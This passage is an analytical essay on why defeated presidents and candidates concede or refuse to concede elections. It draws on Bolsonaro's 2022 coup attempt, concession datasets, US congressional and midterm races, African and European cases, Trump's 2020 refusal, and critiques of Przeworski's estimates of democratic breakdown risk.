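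Bolsonaro's supporters blocked roads and camped outside army bases, asking the soldiers to intervene. On 9 November the defence ministry delivered a report on the voting machines. The report identified no fraud, but the ministry insisted the next day that it could not rule fraud out. Bolsonaro's party then asked the electoral court to throw out the votes from the older machines. The court refused within a day and fined the party's coalition millions of dollars.

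Meanwhile, Bolsonaro was asking the heads of the armed forces for help. In meetings that ran into mid-December, he and his defence minister presented drafts of a decree that would have used emergency powers to set the election aside. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, later told the federal police that they had refused. Baptista Júnior said he had refused even to accept a copy of the document on 14 December. He also said that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had offered Bolsonaro his forces, which Garnier denied.

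Baptista Júnior also said that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him. Freire Gomes denied making that threat and said he had only explained the legal consequences. When they testified, investigators were deciding whom to charge, so both men had an interest in looking firm. But if the army had been willing to enforce the decree, it is hard to explain why Bolsonaro never issued it.

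The navy could not have carried out the plan without the army, which has most of the troops. Freire Gomes's refusal alone was therefore enough to stop the other commanders, so he had much less need to coordinate with others than a protester does. He still had to consider whether his subordinates would obey an order to overturn an election, and American officials had spent months urging the armed forces to respect the vote. It is unclear from his testimony how far he acted out of duty or prudence.

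Bolsonaro flew to Florida on 30 December, and Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, many of them hoping to provoke the army into taking over. By then Lula already commanded the government, so they were too late to keep Bolsonaro in office. Lula put federal officials in charge of the capital's police and declined to hand the operation to the generals. The police retook the buildings that evening. The army had refused to carry out a coup in December, but part of it was still protecting people who wanted one, and soldiers kept the police out of the protesters' camp at army headquarters until the next morning. The police then detained more than a thousand people. Lula dismissed the new army commander two weeks later.

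In June 2023 the electoral court barred Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030. On 11 September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted him, by four votes to one, of attempting a coup and related crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Garnier got 24 years. Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior appeared as witnesses. Bolsonaro began serving his sentence that November. Congress then passed a bill to shorten the sentences for such crimes, and Lula vetoed it in January 2026, though Congress can override a veto.

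The next Brazilian commander asked to help a defeated president stay in power will know that the one who agreed was punished. That should make refusals harder to organise, unless officers come to expect a friendly Congress to shield them from punishment. But the prospect of punishment gives an incumbent who has already committed crimes in office more reason to stay. Jammeh withdrew his concession two days after a member of the winning side talked of prosecuting him, and he left only when he had somewhere safe to go.

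## Which losing incumbents concede, and what does conceding change?

Few losing presidents go as far as Jammeh or Bolsonaro did, but nobody had counted how many concede until the political scientist Anne Meng began to. She later extended the count with Andrew Little, who co-wrote the model in which an incumbent treats the election result as a measure of her own popularity.

Meng (2024), in *Throwin' in the Towel*, recorded whether the highest-placed loser of each presidential election clearly acknowledged defeat, and how many days that took. The first version of her dataset covered 638 elections in 107 countries from 1980 to 2020, according to *Presidential Election Concessions* (2024), a report by Stanford's CDDRL research centre on a seminar she gave there. She calls an explicit admission of defeat a strong concession and a vague statement a weak one. Her third category, no concession,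 includes losers who refused to concede and those who made no statement.

That third category groups candidates who challenged the count in court with those who said nothing to the press. The dataset also covers only what losers said, so a president who left on time without a speech would fall into the same category as one who called out the army.

Losers concede more often in democracies than in autocracies, and their sex and ideology make little difference. Concessions are more likely when the winner's margin is between 5% and 10%. After a closer race, the loser may hope for a recount, and in an autocracy, a much bigger margin may mean the government faked the result.

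*Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (Brown and Treadwell, 2025) reports from the extended data that strong concessions have become more common over two decades and passed 60% in 2020–24. But Little, summarising the paper on social media, wrote that the rise is mainly in unfair elections. If so, many of the additional concessions came from losers who had good reason not to concede.

### Why losing incumbents look gracious

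Meng's most surprising result is that losing incumbents concede more often than losing challengers. This must be partly because the two groups lose different elections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incumbents stand for re-election. Forty of them rig the vote and win. The other 60 hold fair elections, of which they win 40 and lose 20. Suppose also that incumbents and challengers both concede 80% of fair defeats and 10% of rigged ones. The 20 losing incumbents all lost fairly, so 80% of them concede. Of the 80 losing challengers, half lost fairly and half were cheated, so only 45% concede. The 35-point gap arises entirely because incumbents don't lose the elections they rig.

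An incumbent determined to stay in office can also act before there is a result, by jailing the strongest opponent or cancelling the vote. The incumbents who lose are mostly those who were willing to risk losing, misjudged the voters, or were too weak to prevent a loss. Their high rate of concession is therefore weak evidence of what other incumbents would do if they lost.

Little nevertheless thinks the difference is "probably causal", meaning that holding office itself makes a loser more likely to concede. One plausible reason is that a president whose own government ran the election can't easily claim that the opposition stole it. Another is that refusing to concede is a much bigger step for a president, who has to find soldiers and officials willing to help, than for a challenger, who can complain for years with few consequences.

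John Mahama of Ghana conceded quickly when he lost the presidency in 2016 by about nine percentage points. He ran again as a challenger in 2020, lost by about four points, rejected the result and took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against him. The closer margin may explain the difference just as well as his move from incumbent to challenger, but comparing the same man in the same country rules out some other explanations.

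### Does one concession lead to another?

In her 2024 abstract, Meng wrote that precedent matters: a loser is more likely to concede if the previous loser did. Stanford CDDRL reported from the same seminar that past concessions do not guarantee future ones. Both could be true, since a precedent can make a concession more likely without guaranteeing one. But the abstract of the version that runs to 2024, *Presidential Election Concessions*, no longer lists precedent among the findings, and Little says there is weak evidence that conceding is a norm, so the later assessment should replace the earlier one.

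As with breakdown rates, lasting differences between countries could link successive concessions even without a norm. If losers conceded 90% of the time in half of all countries and 20% of the time in the other half, regardless of what the previous loser did, then across all countries a loser whose predecessor conceded would still concede about 77% of the time, compared with about 28% for a loser whose predecessor did not. Evidence of a norm would have to come from within a country, as a change in behaviour after a loser first conceded or first refused.

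### Losing candidates for Congress

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has counted concessions in far more detail, but only for the United States. Its *Refusing to admit defeat?* covers 884 contested House and Senate races in 2020 and 2022. The researchers excluded 31 in which the runner-up belonged to neither major party. Three assistants independently searched social media and the press for statements by each remaining runner-up. Runners-up who first refused but later conceded usually count as having conceded.

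| Losing candidates | Conceded | Made no statement | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, 2020 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Republicans, 2020 | 45% | 34% | 20% |
| Democrats, 2022 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Republicans, 2022 | 59% | 32% | 8% |

(The rates for both parties combined add up to 104%, so the party figures are safer to use.)

Republican refusals to concede fell from 43 in 2020, when Trump was refusing to accept his own defeat, to 18 in 2022. This suggests that candidates follow their party's leader. But the candidates and districts also changed between the two elections, and some who refused in 2020 may not have run again.

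Losers were most likely to concede when they lost by 5 to 10 points, the same range as in Meng's data. In that range, 85% conceded in 2020 and all conceded in 2022. In races decided by more than 30 points, only about half conceded, and most of the others made no statement. Those landslides were not rigged, so the low rate probably reflects how little attention the losers received.

In the closest races of 2020, 38% of losing Republicans refused to concede and 48% conceded. Those percentages are consistent with eight and ten candidates out of 21, so the pattern depends on a few people. In 2022, the refusal rate in the closest races was 4%. In 2020, 15% of Republicans who lost by more than 30 points also refused to concede, although no recount could have helped them.

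Losing candidates who had previously held elected office conceded more often than amateurs did (68% against 43% among Republicans in 2020, and 91% against 69% among Democrats in 2022). Experienced politicians have a reputation to protect and may want to run again, which fits Przeworski's argument about the chance of return. But the gap mostly reflects amateurs who said nothing. In 2020, experienced Republicans refused to concede almost as often as amateur ones (16% against 21%), though there were only about 19 experienced Republicans.

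None of these candidates commanded an army or ran a ministry, so the counts are useful evidence of what politicians feel obliged to say after a defeat, but much weaker evidence of when a government will leave office.

### The midterms of November 2026

Republicans had less reason to attack the count in 2024 because Trump won, but two of their Senate candidates still refused to concede for more than a week, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Two Republicans who lost Senate races refuse to concede*. One of them, Eric Hovde of Wisconsin, had promised the day before the vote to accept the result. He lost by about 29,000 votes out of 3.4 million, questioned how Milwaukee had counted its ballots, and conceded on 18 November. Bob Casey, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, also waited, conceding on 21 November. He trailed by about a third of a percentage point, close enough to trigger an automatic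 recount.

The evidence for the midterms of 3 November 2026 comes from journalists and is less systematic than Bright Line Watch's. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with 254 House seats and 18 races still undecided six days later. AP's *False claims of rigged elections are limited* reports that large numbers of defeated Republicans conceded and that there was no wave of lawsuits. Mike Lawler, a New York congressman, conceded while thousands of ballots in his district were still uncounted, because he wanted to stop rumours about them. Chopra and Schmidt's *US pro-Trump election deniers crash against 'blue tsunami'* (2026) reports that Andy Biggs, who had joined the attempt to overturn the 2020 result, lost the race for governor of Arizona and blamed low turnout. The Week's *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (2026) cites *Wired*'s finding that nearly all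 the election deniers on the ballot lost and that none of them questioned the results.

A Democrat was among those who held out. WLRN's *Democrat Nicole Locklin will not concede to in FL-26 race* (2026) reported that Locklin trailed a Republican congressman in Florida by about 1,700 votes out of 229,804. She demanded records that would explain why her apparent lead of 2,545 votes had disappeared on election night. The Associated Press blamed a data entry error that it had quickly corrected, and the county election supervisors said too few ballots remained to change the result. But the AP had not yet called the race, and Bright Line Watch times concessions from that call, so it was too early to count her as refusing to concede.

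Many analysts attribute the Republican concessions to the size of the defeat. David Becker, who runs a non-partisan election research centre, doubts this because Trump and his allies have alleged fraud after heavy losses before. The 2020 figures support him for individual races. But size may matter when a whole party loses everywhere at once, since fraud would have had to succeed in dozens of states under officials of both parties.

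The other explanation is that Trump accepted the result on election night, and his party followed. Most of these candidates had conceded before he changed his mind a few days later.

### What African presidents faced after leaving

A losing president has more to worry about than a losing congressman. Brown and Treadwell list physical safety, prosecution (justified or not), prestige, and the prospect of a decent job. Their evidence comes from Africa, where incumbents have been conceding since 1991. Mathieu Kérékou of Benin and Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia conceded that year, in their countries' first multiparty elections after long one-party rule. Abdou Diouf of Senegal followed in 2000, Goodluck Jonathan of Nigeria in 2015, and George Weah of Liberia in 2023. In 2024 the governing side conceded in Senegal, Botswana, Mauritius and Ghana. Lazarus Chakwera of Malawi conceded in September 2025.

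Leaving office by the rules is generally safer for a ruler than holding on until removed by force. In Archigos, a dataset on the world's rulers compiled by Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza, those who left by the ordinary procedure mostly avoided exile, prison and violent death, while those whom others removed by force often did not. The comparison somewhat overstates the safety of conceding, because rulers who have committed the worst abuses are also the least likely to leave willingly. Still, refusing to leave can end badly. Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire lost the 2010 election, refused to leave, and fought a civil war in which about 3,000 people died. His opponents captured him in April 2011, and he spent more than seven years in custody before the International Criminal Court acquitted him.

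Conceding did not protect Zambian presidents from the courts. Kaunda's successors changed the constitution in 1996 so that he could not run again, and detained him the next year on suspicion of supporting a coup. Rupiah Banda conceded in 2011. Parliament removed his immunity in 2013, and prosecutors charged him over an oil deal, though a court acquitted him. Edgar Lungu knew all this when he lost in 2021, but he conceded too, and Banda was one of the people who urged him to.

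Lungu conceded even though he had reason to fear prosecution, so that fear alone can't explain which incumbents concede. He may have thought he would lose a fight, or that refusing would bring worse charges. Fear seems to have mattered more to Jammeh, who had much more to answer for.

Immunity is an obvious remedy. Benin's transitional authorities granted it to Kérékou when he lost, and he left office peacefully and won the presidency back in 1996. But whoever controls the next parliament can usually revoke immunity, as happened to Banda. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo have found that departing dictators are better protected when they leave behind a constitution they wrote. Such constitutions usually protect the old regime's friends and property too, which is a drawback for the new democracy.

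Exile has also become less dependable. Daniel Krcmaric dates the change to 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. He found that leaders responsible for atrocities were much less likely than other leaders to flee abroad after that year, but not before it. His evidence covers rulers losing power in general, few of whom had lost an election. Jammeh found refuge in Equatorial Guinea, which has not joined the court, but Gambian authorities seized his properties and the United States confiscated a mansion in Maryland.

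Pensions and prizes appeal most to leaders who have stolen the least. Yoweri Museveni, who has ruled Uganda since 1986, implied this when he said he was not poor enough for the Ibrahim Prize, an award of several million dollars for African leaders who govern well and respect term limits. Judges have awarded the prize six times since 2007, not counting an honorary award to Nelson Mandela. None of the six winners had lost the presidency in an election, so their awards are not evidence of whether money helps a loser to concede. Zambia pays its former presidents a pension and other benefits but withdraws them if they return to politics, as it did with Lungu in 2023. Such a rule may encourage a losing president to concede by making retirement more comfortable, but it may also discourage conceding by making a comeback more expensive.

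Brown and Treadwell also recommend appointments, fellowships and telephone calls from foreign leaders. Barack Obama called Jonathan to thank him, and West African governments later made Jonathan a mediator in Mali. He had already conceded, so these rewards could only influence later losers. Most of their other examples, such as Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique and Jakaya Kikwete of Tanzania, left office because of term limits, not because they lost an election. The proposals are cheap and may well help, but no one has yet compared countries where losers could expect such treatment with countries where they could not.

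### Ghana, Hungary and Serbia

Mahamudu Bawumia, Ghana's vice president and the governing party's candidate, lost to Mahama by about fifteen points in December 2024. He conceded the next day, before the official announcement. Ghana's two main parties had alternated in office every eight years for a quarter of a century, so the losers had good reason to expect to return to power. His party has since chosen him to run again in 2028. Some of its other leading figures have fared worse. Within weeks of the handover, a special prosecutor declared the former finance minister, Ken Ofori-Atta, a wanted man, and later charged him with corruption.

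A fifteen-point defeat is a weak test of a party's willingness to give up power, because a government that unpopular would struggle to stay in office even if it tried. The party faced a much harder test in 2008, when it was in government and lost a presidential run-off by less than half a percentage point. It handed over power, and won the presidency back eight years later.

Viktor Orbán conceded in April 2026 after sixteen years as Hungary's prime minister. His government had rewritten the electoral law to favour the largest party and had brought much of the press under owners friendly to it. Péter Magyar, who won the election and succeeded him as prime minister, had promised to recover public money that he accused Orbán's circle of taking. Orbán therefore had reason to hold on, at least on the simple view that incumbents refuse to concede when they fear what the winner will do to them.

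But Orbán had lost before. He was voted out after his first term in a close election in 2002, left office, and returned in 2010 with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution, so he knew better than most politicians that defeat can be temporary. Hungary also depends on money from the EU, which was already withholding some of it over the rule of law. Refusing to concede would have been very expensive, and Orbán's advantages in the media and the electoral law could help him win an election but were of little use after he had lost one.

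Aleksandar Vučić, whose party had governed Serbia for fourteen years, conceded on 25 October 2026, about an hour and a half after the polls closed. He lost to a list of candidates backed by the student movement that had been protesting since November 2024, when a concrete canopy at a railway station collapsed and killed 16 people. The Korea Times' *Serbia's strongman leader Vucic concedes defeat to student-led movement* (2026) quotes him telling supporters that "the Students' List has won". Like Bryan's party chairman in 1896, he accepted the result but did not accept that the contest had been clean, and he blamed the independent media, unnamed European countries and the "American deep state".

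The students' supporters had complaints of their own. Yeni Şafak's *Serbia’s Vucic concedes defeat to student-backed opposition* mentions more than 300 reports of possible irregularities, including voters photographing their ballots, which can prove to an employer or a party agent that they voted as instructed. These practices could have helped only in a closer race. A projection by CRTA, an independent monitoring group, gave the students 51.5% and Vučić's coalition 40.4%, and a projection by two other organisations was within about a point of both figures.

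Those projections let Serbians know who had won without relying on the government. The students had also shown over two years that they could fill the streets. Under the coordination models, an incumbent in that position would leave before the protest starts, and Vučić's speech fits this well. He had also said on the morning of the vote that he would accept defeat, according to Sabah's Turkish-language report *Sırbistan'da Vucic seçim mağlubiyetini kabul etti*. That promise is weaker evidence, since Hovde had made one too.

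It is less clear what Vučić gave up that night. Yeni Şafak calls him the president of Serbia, while Sabah calls him a former president who was running for prime minister. If he still held the presidency, he was conceding the parliament and the government but keeping his own office, whose term runs into 2027. Either way, these reports date from the night of the vote and the day after, when his party still ran the ministries, so they are evidence that he conceded but not yet that power changed hands.

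All three losers faced a clear defeat and would have faced severe consequences for refusing to concede, so their concessions don't show whether they acted from fear of those consequences or respect for the vote. The chance of returning to power was best in Ghana, where losing parties had done so almost routinely, and least certain in Serbia. Since the Serbian government conceded anyway, a good chance of return may not be necessary for concession when refusal is this unlikely to succeed.

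### Do concessions prevent protests?

Little and Meng find fewer protests, including fewer alleging fraud, after elections in which the loser conceded. Stanford CDDRL adds that strong concessions are also associated with less violence. Meng cautions that this does not establish causation. At least two other explanations could account for the same pattern.

Fair elections give losers less to complain about, so they produce more concessions and fewer protests. Protests could also influence concessions, since a candidate may decide to fight on if supporters gather in the streets but has little choice except to concede if they stay home. Comparing elections of similar quality would remove much of the distortion caused by differences in fairness. Working out whether the protests or the concession came first requires information about timing, and Meng's record of how many days each loser took to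 concede could help if someone matched it with the dates on which protests began and ended.

Concessions by incumbents and challengers probably also work differently. A challenger's concession leaves the losing side's protesters without a leader or an official grievance, whereas an incumbent's concession means the winning side no longer needs to protest. In Belgrade, people who might have besieged the election commission instead drove around honking their horns and dismantled the camp that Vučić's loyalists had kept in a city park for over a year. Averaging over both kinds of loser may hide a large effect for incumbents, who are the smaller group.

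### What the losing side believes

Losing lowers people's trust in elections even when nobody refuses to concede. *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson 2026) calls the difference between how winners and losers see democracy one of the most consistent findings in political science. Losing affects politicians too. *Unsuccessful Candidates Are More Concerned About Electoral Fairness Than Election Winners* (Senninger, Bækgaard and Seeberg 2026) estimates that losing raises a candidate's concern about fairness by 0.46 points on a five-point index, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.82, so the effect could be small or very large. Defeat seems to make candidates more suspicious just before they have to decide whether to concede.

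Joanne Miller, Christina Farhart and Kyle Saunders studied American voters using five national surveys from 2016 to 2020. University of Delaware's *Losers' Conspiracy* reports that in four of the five, people on the losing side became more inclined to believe in conspiracies in general. Each survey interviewed the same people before and after an election, so the result can't simply mean that suspicious people tend to back losers. The period includes Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, which she conceded the next day, and Trump's in 2020. A concession may limit this reaction, but the surveys were not designed to test that.

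A proper test would describe the same defeat to two groups of voters, tell only one group that their candidate had conceded, and compare their trust in the result. For *Elite Rhetoric Can Undermine Democratic Norms* (2021), Katherine Clayton and colleagues ran a related experiment before the 2020 election. They randomly assigned some Americans to read several of Trump's posts attacking the legitimacy of the vote. Among people who approved of Trump, those who read the posts had less confidence in elections and were more likely to think that the election would be rigged. The posts had no measurable effect on support for political violence or belief in democracy. The experiment shows that a leader can lower his supporters' trust, but it did not test whether he can restore it by conceding after months of telling them the vote was crooked.

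Trump nearly provided that second test himself in November 2026. On election night he told the *New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, according to The News International's *'Not Honest'* (2026). Researchers at the University of Washington who track election rumours found very little talk of a stolen election over the following days. Over the weekend Trump began sharing posts from people who doubted the results, and on Monday he asked whether anybody really believed the election was honest. Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It’s Not Dead Yet* describes a graph that one of the researchers published that day, showing a spike in posts on X about rigged and dishonest elections.

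The size of the Republican defeat barely changed between Wednesday and Monday, so it can't explain the spike. Trump's change of mind is the obvious cause, though he was partly repeating doubts that others had already posted. The graph counts posts, many of which may have come from people mocking him. Trump was not on the ballot, so this was only a party leader accepting and then doubting other people's defeats.

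### Conceding a rigged election

Most of this evidence presents conceding as good, which it usually is after a fair election, but Little and Meng warn that it may harm democracy when the election was not free and fair. Citizens see that the person best placed to dispute the government's count has accepted it. People who were ready to protest may then conclude that others will stay at home, and foreign governments get an excuse to recognise the winner. On the coordination account, a challenger who was cheated can help democracy by refusing to concede as much as a defeated president can by conceding.

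Concession rates are a poor measure of democratic health, because they would also rise if opposition candidates in autocracies began to concede out of fear or for bribes. Little observes that concessions have risen mainly in unfair elections, so this may be happening, though some of those candidates may simply have lost to a government that was popular as well as unfair. It is just as easy to mistake a refusal to concede for evidence of an unfair election, because sore losers also claim they were cheated.

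Outside evidence about the count is the best way to tell a genuine concession from a coerced one. In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition collected and posted online printed tallies from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, which showed a large victory for its candidate, Edmundo González. In September, González signed a letter acknowledging the court ruling confirming Maduro's victory, then flew to Spain. The president of the National Assembly displayed the letter on television. González said that Maduro's officials had given him a choice between signing it and facing the consequences.

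## How well does a long record predict the next handover?

By 2020 the United States had more practice than any other country at obeying election results, with 22 peaceful defeats of the president's party by Przeworski's count. That September, after Donald Trump declined to promise that he would accept a defeat, the political scientist Henry Farrell interviewed Przeworski for the *Washington Post*. *Profesor Adam Przeworski w "Washington Post" o prezydencie Trumpie* (Concilium Civitas, 2020) reprints the interview, in which Przeworski put the chance that either side would not respect the result at 1 in 1.8 million elections. Trump lost the election five weeks later and tried to stay in office.

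### What the estimate measured

Przeworski has published at least four versions of this estimate. Two weeks after the vote, *"American Exceptionalism" and the 2020 Election* (Przeworski, 2020) gave a slightly different number. His 2021 article on the election gave a much smaller one, and *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (Przeworski, 2025) returned to the first number but changed the unit.

| Date | What might happen | Chance | Past alternations |
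|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Either side does not respect the result | 1 in 1.8 million elections | 22 |
| November 2020 | The system breaks down | 1 in 1.6 million elections | 22 |
| 2021 | The constitutional order breaks down in 2020 | About 1 in 1 billion | 22 |
| February 2025 | Democracy dies | 1 in 1.8 million country-years | 23 |

He does not explain the changes. A chance of 1 in 1.8 million per year is about 1 in 450,000 over a four-year presidential term, so the 2025 version is four times as high as the first, although an extra alternation should have lowered it. He was probably repeating the old number from memory, since rerunning the model with a new unit and a new count is unlikely to have given exactly the same answer.

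The count is odd too, because adding the changes of party in 2021 and 2025 to 22 makes 24. He may have left out 2021 because of the violence, or he may have started from a different total. (If Andrew Jackson's defeat of John Quincy Adams in 1828 counts, the president's party had already lost 23 times by 2016.)

The kind of event counted matters more than the arithmetic. Przeworski's data cover constitutional breakdowns, such as coups and cancelled elections. In 2021 he wrote that nobody had systematically recorded cases in which a loser refused to concede and the winner took office amid violence, so he could not assign them a probability. The September wording was therefore stronger than his data could support. He still considered 2020 an anomaly, because he could find no such event in any other rich democracy with a long history of alternation in power.

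Even as an estimate of breakdown, the number is far too precise. No spell in his table broke down after more than six alternations, and only 18 lasted that long, so a figure for 22 extends a curve well past the last breakdown. Suppose the risk of a breakdown before the next alternation is 4% after six, as in the table. The risk after 22 is then about 1 in 1.6 million if each further alternation halves it, but about 1 in 2,500 if each cuts it by a quarter. Eighteen unbroken spells are too few to show which curve is right.

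Przeworski defends the use of past data by noting that the United States in 2020 was close to earlier observations in income and number of alternations. But he also calls the country an outlier in its number of alternations, so those earlier observations must mostly be its own elections. He reports that leaving the United States out does not change his results, but without it, a prediction for a country with 22 alternations depends entirely on countries that had fewer.

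A tiny estimate also depends on the model being right. If there is one chance in a thousand that the model leaves out something important, and the true risk in that case is 5%, then the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000. That is ninety times Przeworski's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on an unsigned personal blog, similarly criticised Przeworski's precision before the election. In the dataset it used, democracies more than 50 years old went a combined 1,076 years without one becoming a dictatorship. If each year were a separate trial, the annual risk could be anything from zero to about 0.3%. The real uncertainty is larger, because those years came from only 25 countries and one recession can endanger many countries at once. The blogger estimated the risk at 0.2%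 to 1% a year, largely by judgement. That may be too high, since the formula behind it starts by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely, but the criticism of Przeworski is sound.

People who considered Trump himself made better predictions than the model. The experts in Bright Line Watch's *American Democracy on the Eve of the 2020 Election* (2020) expected destabilising rhetoric from him and saw a substantial risk of disputes over the result. In his November essay, Przeworski himself set the statistics aside and considered what Trump faced if he left office, including possible prosecution and large debts. He expected Trump to declare victory, present himself as a candidate for 2024 and leave office peacefully. These predictions were right, except that Trump's departure was less peaceful than he had expected.

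### The refusal of 2020–21

Joe Biden won the 2020 election by more than 7 million votes and by 306 electoral votes to 232. In *The 2020 US Presidential Election*, Rosenfeld calls the election routine apart from the crisis that followed. Trump claimed victory in the early hours of 4 November, while several states were still counting.

Trump's campaign and its allies filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them, often before judges he had appointed. His attorney general, William Barr, said on 1 December 2020 that the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. On 11 December the Supreme Court, where Trump had appointed three of the nine justices, declined to hear a Texas suit to block the results of four other states.

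Meanwhile, Trump was pressing Republican officials in states he had lost. He invited the leaders of Michigan's legislature to the White House on 20 November, and they said afterwards that they would follow the normal process. Three days later Aaron Van Langevelde, a Republican on Michigan's canvassing board, cast the vote the board needed to certify Biden's win. Rusty Bowers, the speaker of Arizona's house, refused to help replace his state's electors. On 2 January Trump called Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and said he wanted to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin there, but Raffensperger also refused.

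The electors had voted on 14 December. In seven states that Biden won, Republicans signed rival certificates presenting themselves as the electors, though in two of those states they did so only in case a court reversed the result. Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official, wanted to send Georgia a letter saying the department had serious concerns about the vote. Trump considered making Clark acting attorney general. On 3 January the department's senior officials warned Trump that they would resign together if he did, and he dropped the idea. The army's leaders had already said publicly that the military had no role in deciding an election.

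Vice President Mike Pence was due to preside over the count of electoral votes in Congress. John Eastman, a lawyer advising Donald Trump, argued that Pence could reject some states' votes or send them back to the legislatures. Pence told Trump in private that he had no such power, and said so again in a public letter on 6 January 2021.

Trump spoke to a crowd near the White House that day and urged it to march to the Capitol. Rioters broke in shortly after two o'clock, and members of both chambers stopped work and fled. About 140 police officers were injured. Trump waited hours before telling the rioters to go home. Congress came back that evening and finished the count before four in the morning. Eight senators and 139 representatives, all Republicans, supported at least one objection to Biden's votes, but both chambers rejected the objections by wide margins.

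On 7 January Trump said a new administration would take office on the 20th. He left Washington on the morning of the inauguration and did not attend it. About 25,000 National Guard members protected the ceremony.

Most of the people who stopped Trump from overturning the 2020 election were Republicans, and many had campaigned for him. Each faced a narrow question with a fairly clear legal answer, such as whether to certify totals that the counties had already reported. This supports Hadfield and Weingast's argument that people enforce a rule more easily when it is clear. No state official could have given Trump the election alone, because he needed to overturn at least three states even to reach a tie. A tie would have sent the choice to the House, where Republicans controlled most state delegations.

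Voters agreed much less about who had won. In a survey after the 2020 election, Bright Line Watch's *A Democratic Stress Test* found that 86% of people who disapproved of Trump's performance said Biden was definitely the rightful winner, compared with 8% of those who approved. Only 18% of Trump's approvers said Biden had really won, while 30% said Trump had and the rest were unsure or thought nobody knew yet. The coordination models rely on citizens reading the result the same way. In 2020 citizens did not, and Trump's refusal to concede failed because officials would not take part.

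### Did the transfer fail?

Amanda Taub of the *New York Times*, in an article reposted by DesPardes, calls the attack on the Capitol the first time America failed to transfer power peacefully from one president to the next. She has a good case, because the loser spent two months trying to reverse the result, a mob stopped Congress from counting the electoral votes, and troops guarded the winner's inauguration.

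Przeworski argued in 2021 that the US electoral process had not broken down. His view also has good support, since the courts upheld the result, the officials who mattered most refused to change it, and Biden took office on the day the Constitution required.

The two sides agree on the facts but use "transfer" to cover different periods. Trump at first refused to give up power, and the weeks between the vote and the inauguration were not peaceful. He then complied, and the change of command on 20 January was peaceful. Calling this the first failure also means leaving out the secessions before Lincoln's inauguration in 1861.

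The model doesn't give a sensible forecast for 2024, whichever way January 2021 is classified. If it counts as a peaceful alternation, the American total goes up by one, and the model gives a lower risk for the next election than it gave for 2020, even though the transfer of power nearly failed. If it counts as a breakdown, the spell ends and the total returns to zero, so the model treats the United States like a country that has never changed its government through an election. About half of the spells with a total of zero broke down.

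Nobody knows how close the 2020 transfer of power came to failing, because we can't observe what a different vice president would have done. A week after the vote, Pepinsky (2020), in *Were Political Scientists Too Pessimistic About American Democracy?*, wrote that there was still no good way to know how strong American institutions were. The events that followed showed only that they could stop an attempt to overturn the result that many of Trump's own advisers thought had no legal basis. Congress has since closed the route through the vice president, but it can't ensure that the next official in Raffensperger's position will resist pressure as he did. *Prospects for Democratic Breakdown in the United States* argues that a future breakdown is most likely to come through states where one party holds both the legislature and the governorship.

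### The handover of 2024–25

Trump won the presidency back on 5 November 2024. Kamala Harris, the vice president and the governing party's candidate, telephoned him the next day and conceded in a speech that afternoon. Biden received Trump at the White House a week later. Any delay came from Trump's team, which waited until 26 November to sign its transition agreement with the White House. On 6 January 2025 Harris presided over the electoral vote count that confirmed her defeat. It took about half an hour and drew no objections. Biden attended the inauguration.

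After losing the 2024 election, Democrats handed power to opponents who had tried to keep office after losing in 2020. On a strict calculation, that attempt gave Democrats less reason to trust that they could return to office themselves. Their decision to leave anyway is some evidence against the fear that refusals to concede spread.

The long record is much weaker evidence about the Republicans. Przeworski's model counts alternations by country, but parties and their leaders decide whether to leave. The Democrats left quietly in 2017 and 2025, while the Republicans refused to in 2020 and have not lost the presidency since. Przeworski (2014) warned in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* that a party that gave up office once might not do so the next time, because the people and circumstances may be different.

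Przeworski suspects that polarisation is the factor his model lacks. In 1960 about one American partisan in twenty would have been unhappy if their child married into the other party. By 2010 it was half of Republicans and a third of Democrats. In 2016 more than 40% of each party's supporters called the other party a threat to the nation. Hatred of the other side makes defeat feel worse, which gives a loser more reason to risk a fight. He also speculates that polarisation does little harm until a country becomes rich enough for cultural conflicts to outweigh economic ones, in which case the danger would not show up in past data.

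But polarisation can't explain why 2020 differed from the elections before and after it. Americans were deeply divided in 2016 and 2024 as well, and both losers conceded within a day. Polarisation may explain why so many people followed Trump when he refused to concede, but refusing was still his choice.

### How safe are rich, old democracies?

Forecasts of a single handover are shaky, but there is better evidence on whether democracy survives. Przeworski found one collapse in about 1,300 combined years of richer democracies, a rate of 0.08% a year. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. Both rates are reassuring, though far higher than one in a million.

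Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Debate: Why Democracies Survive*, reach a similar conclusion from evidence covering 1920 to 2019. They find that wealth protects multiparty politics, and that competition between parties tends to sustain itself. Even determined demagogues have struggled to stop it, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, adds that the recent rate of decline is not historically unusual. He attributes it mostly to the low incomes and inexperience of countries that became democracies in the late twentieth century, and considers the probability of breakdown in the United States extremely low.

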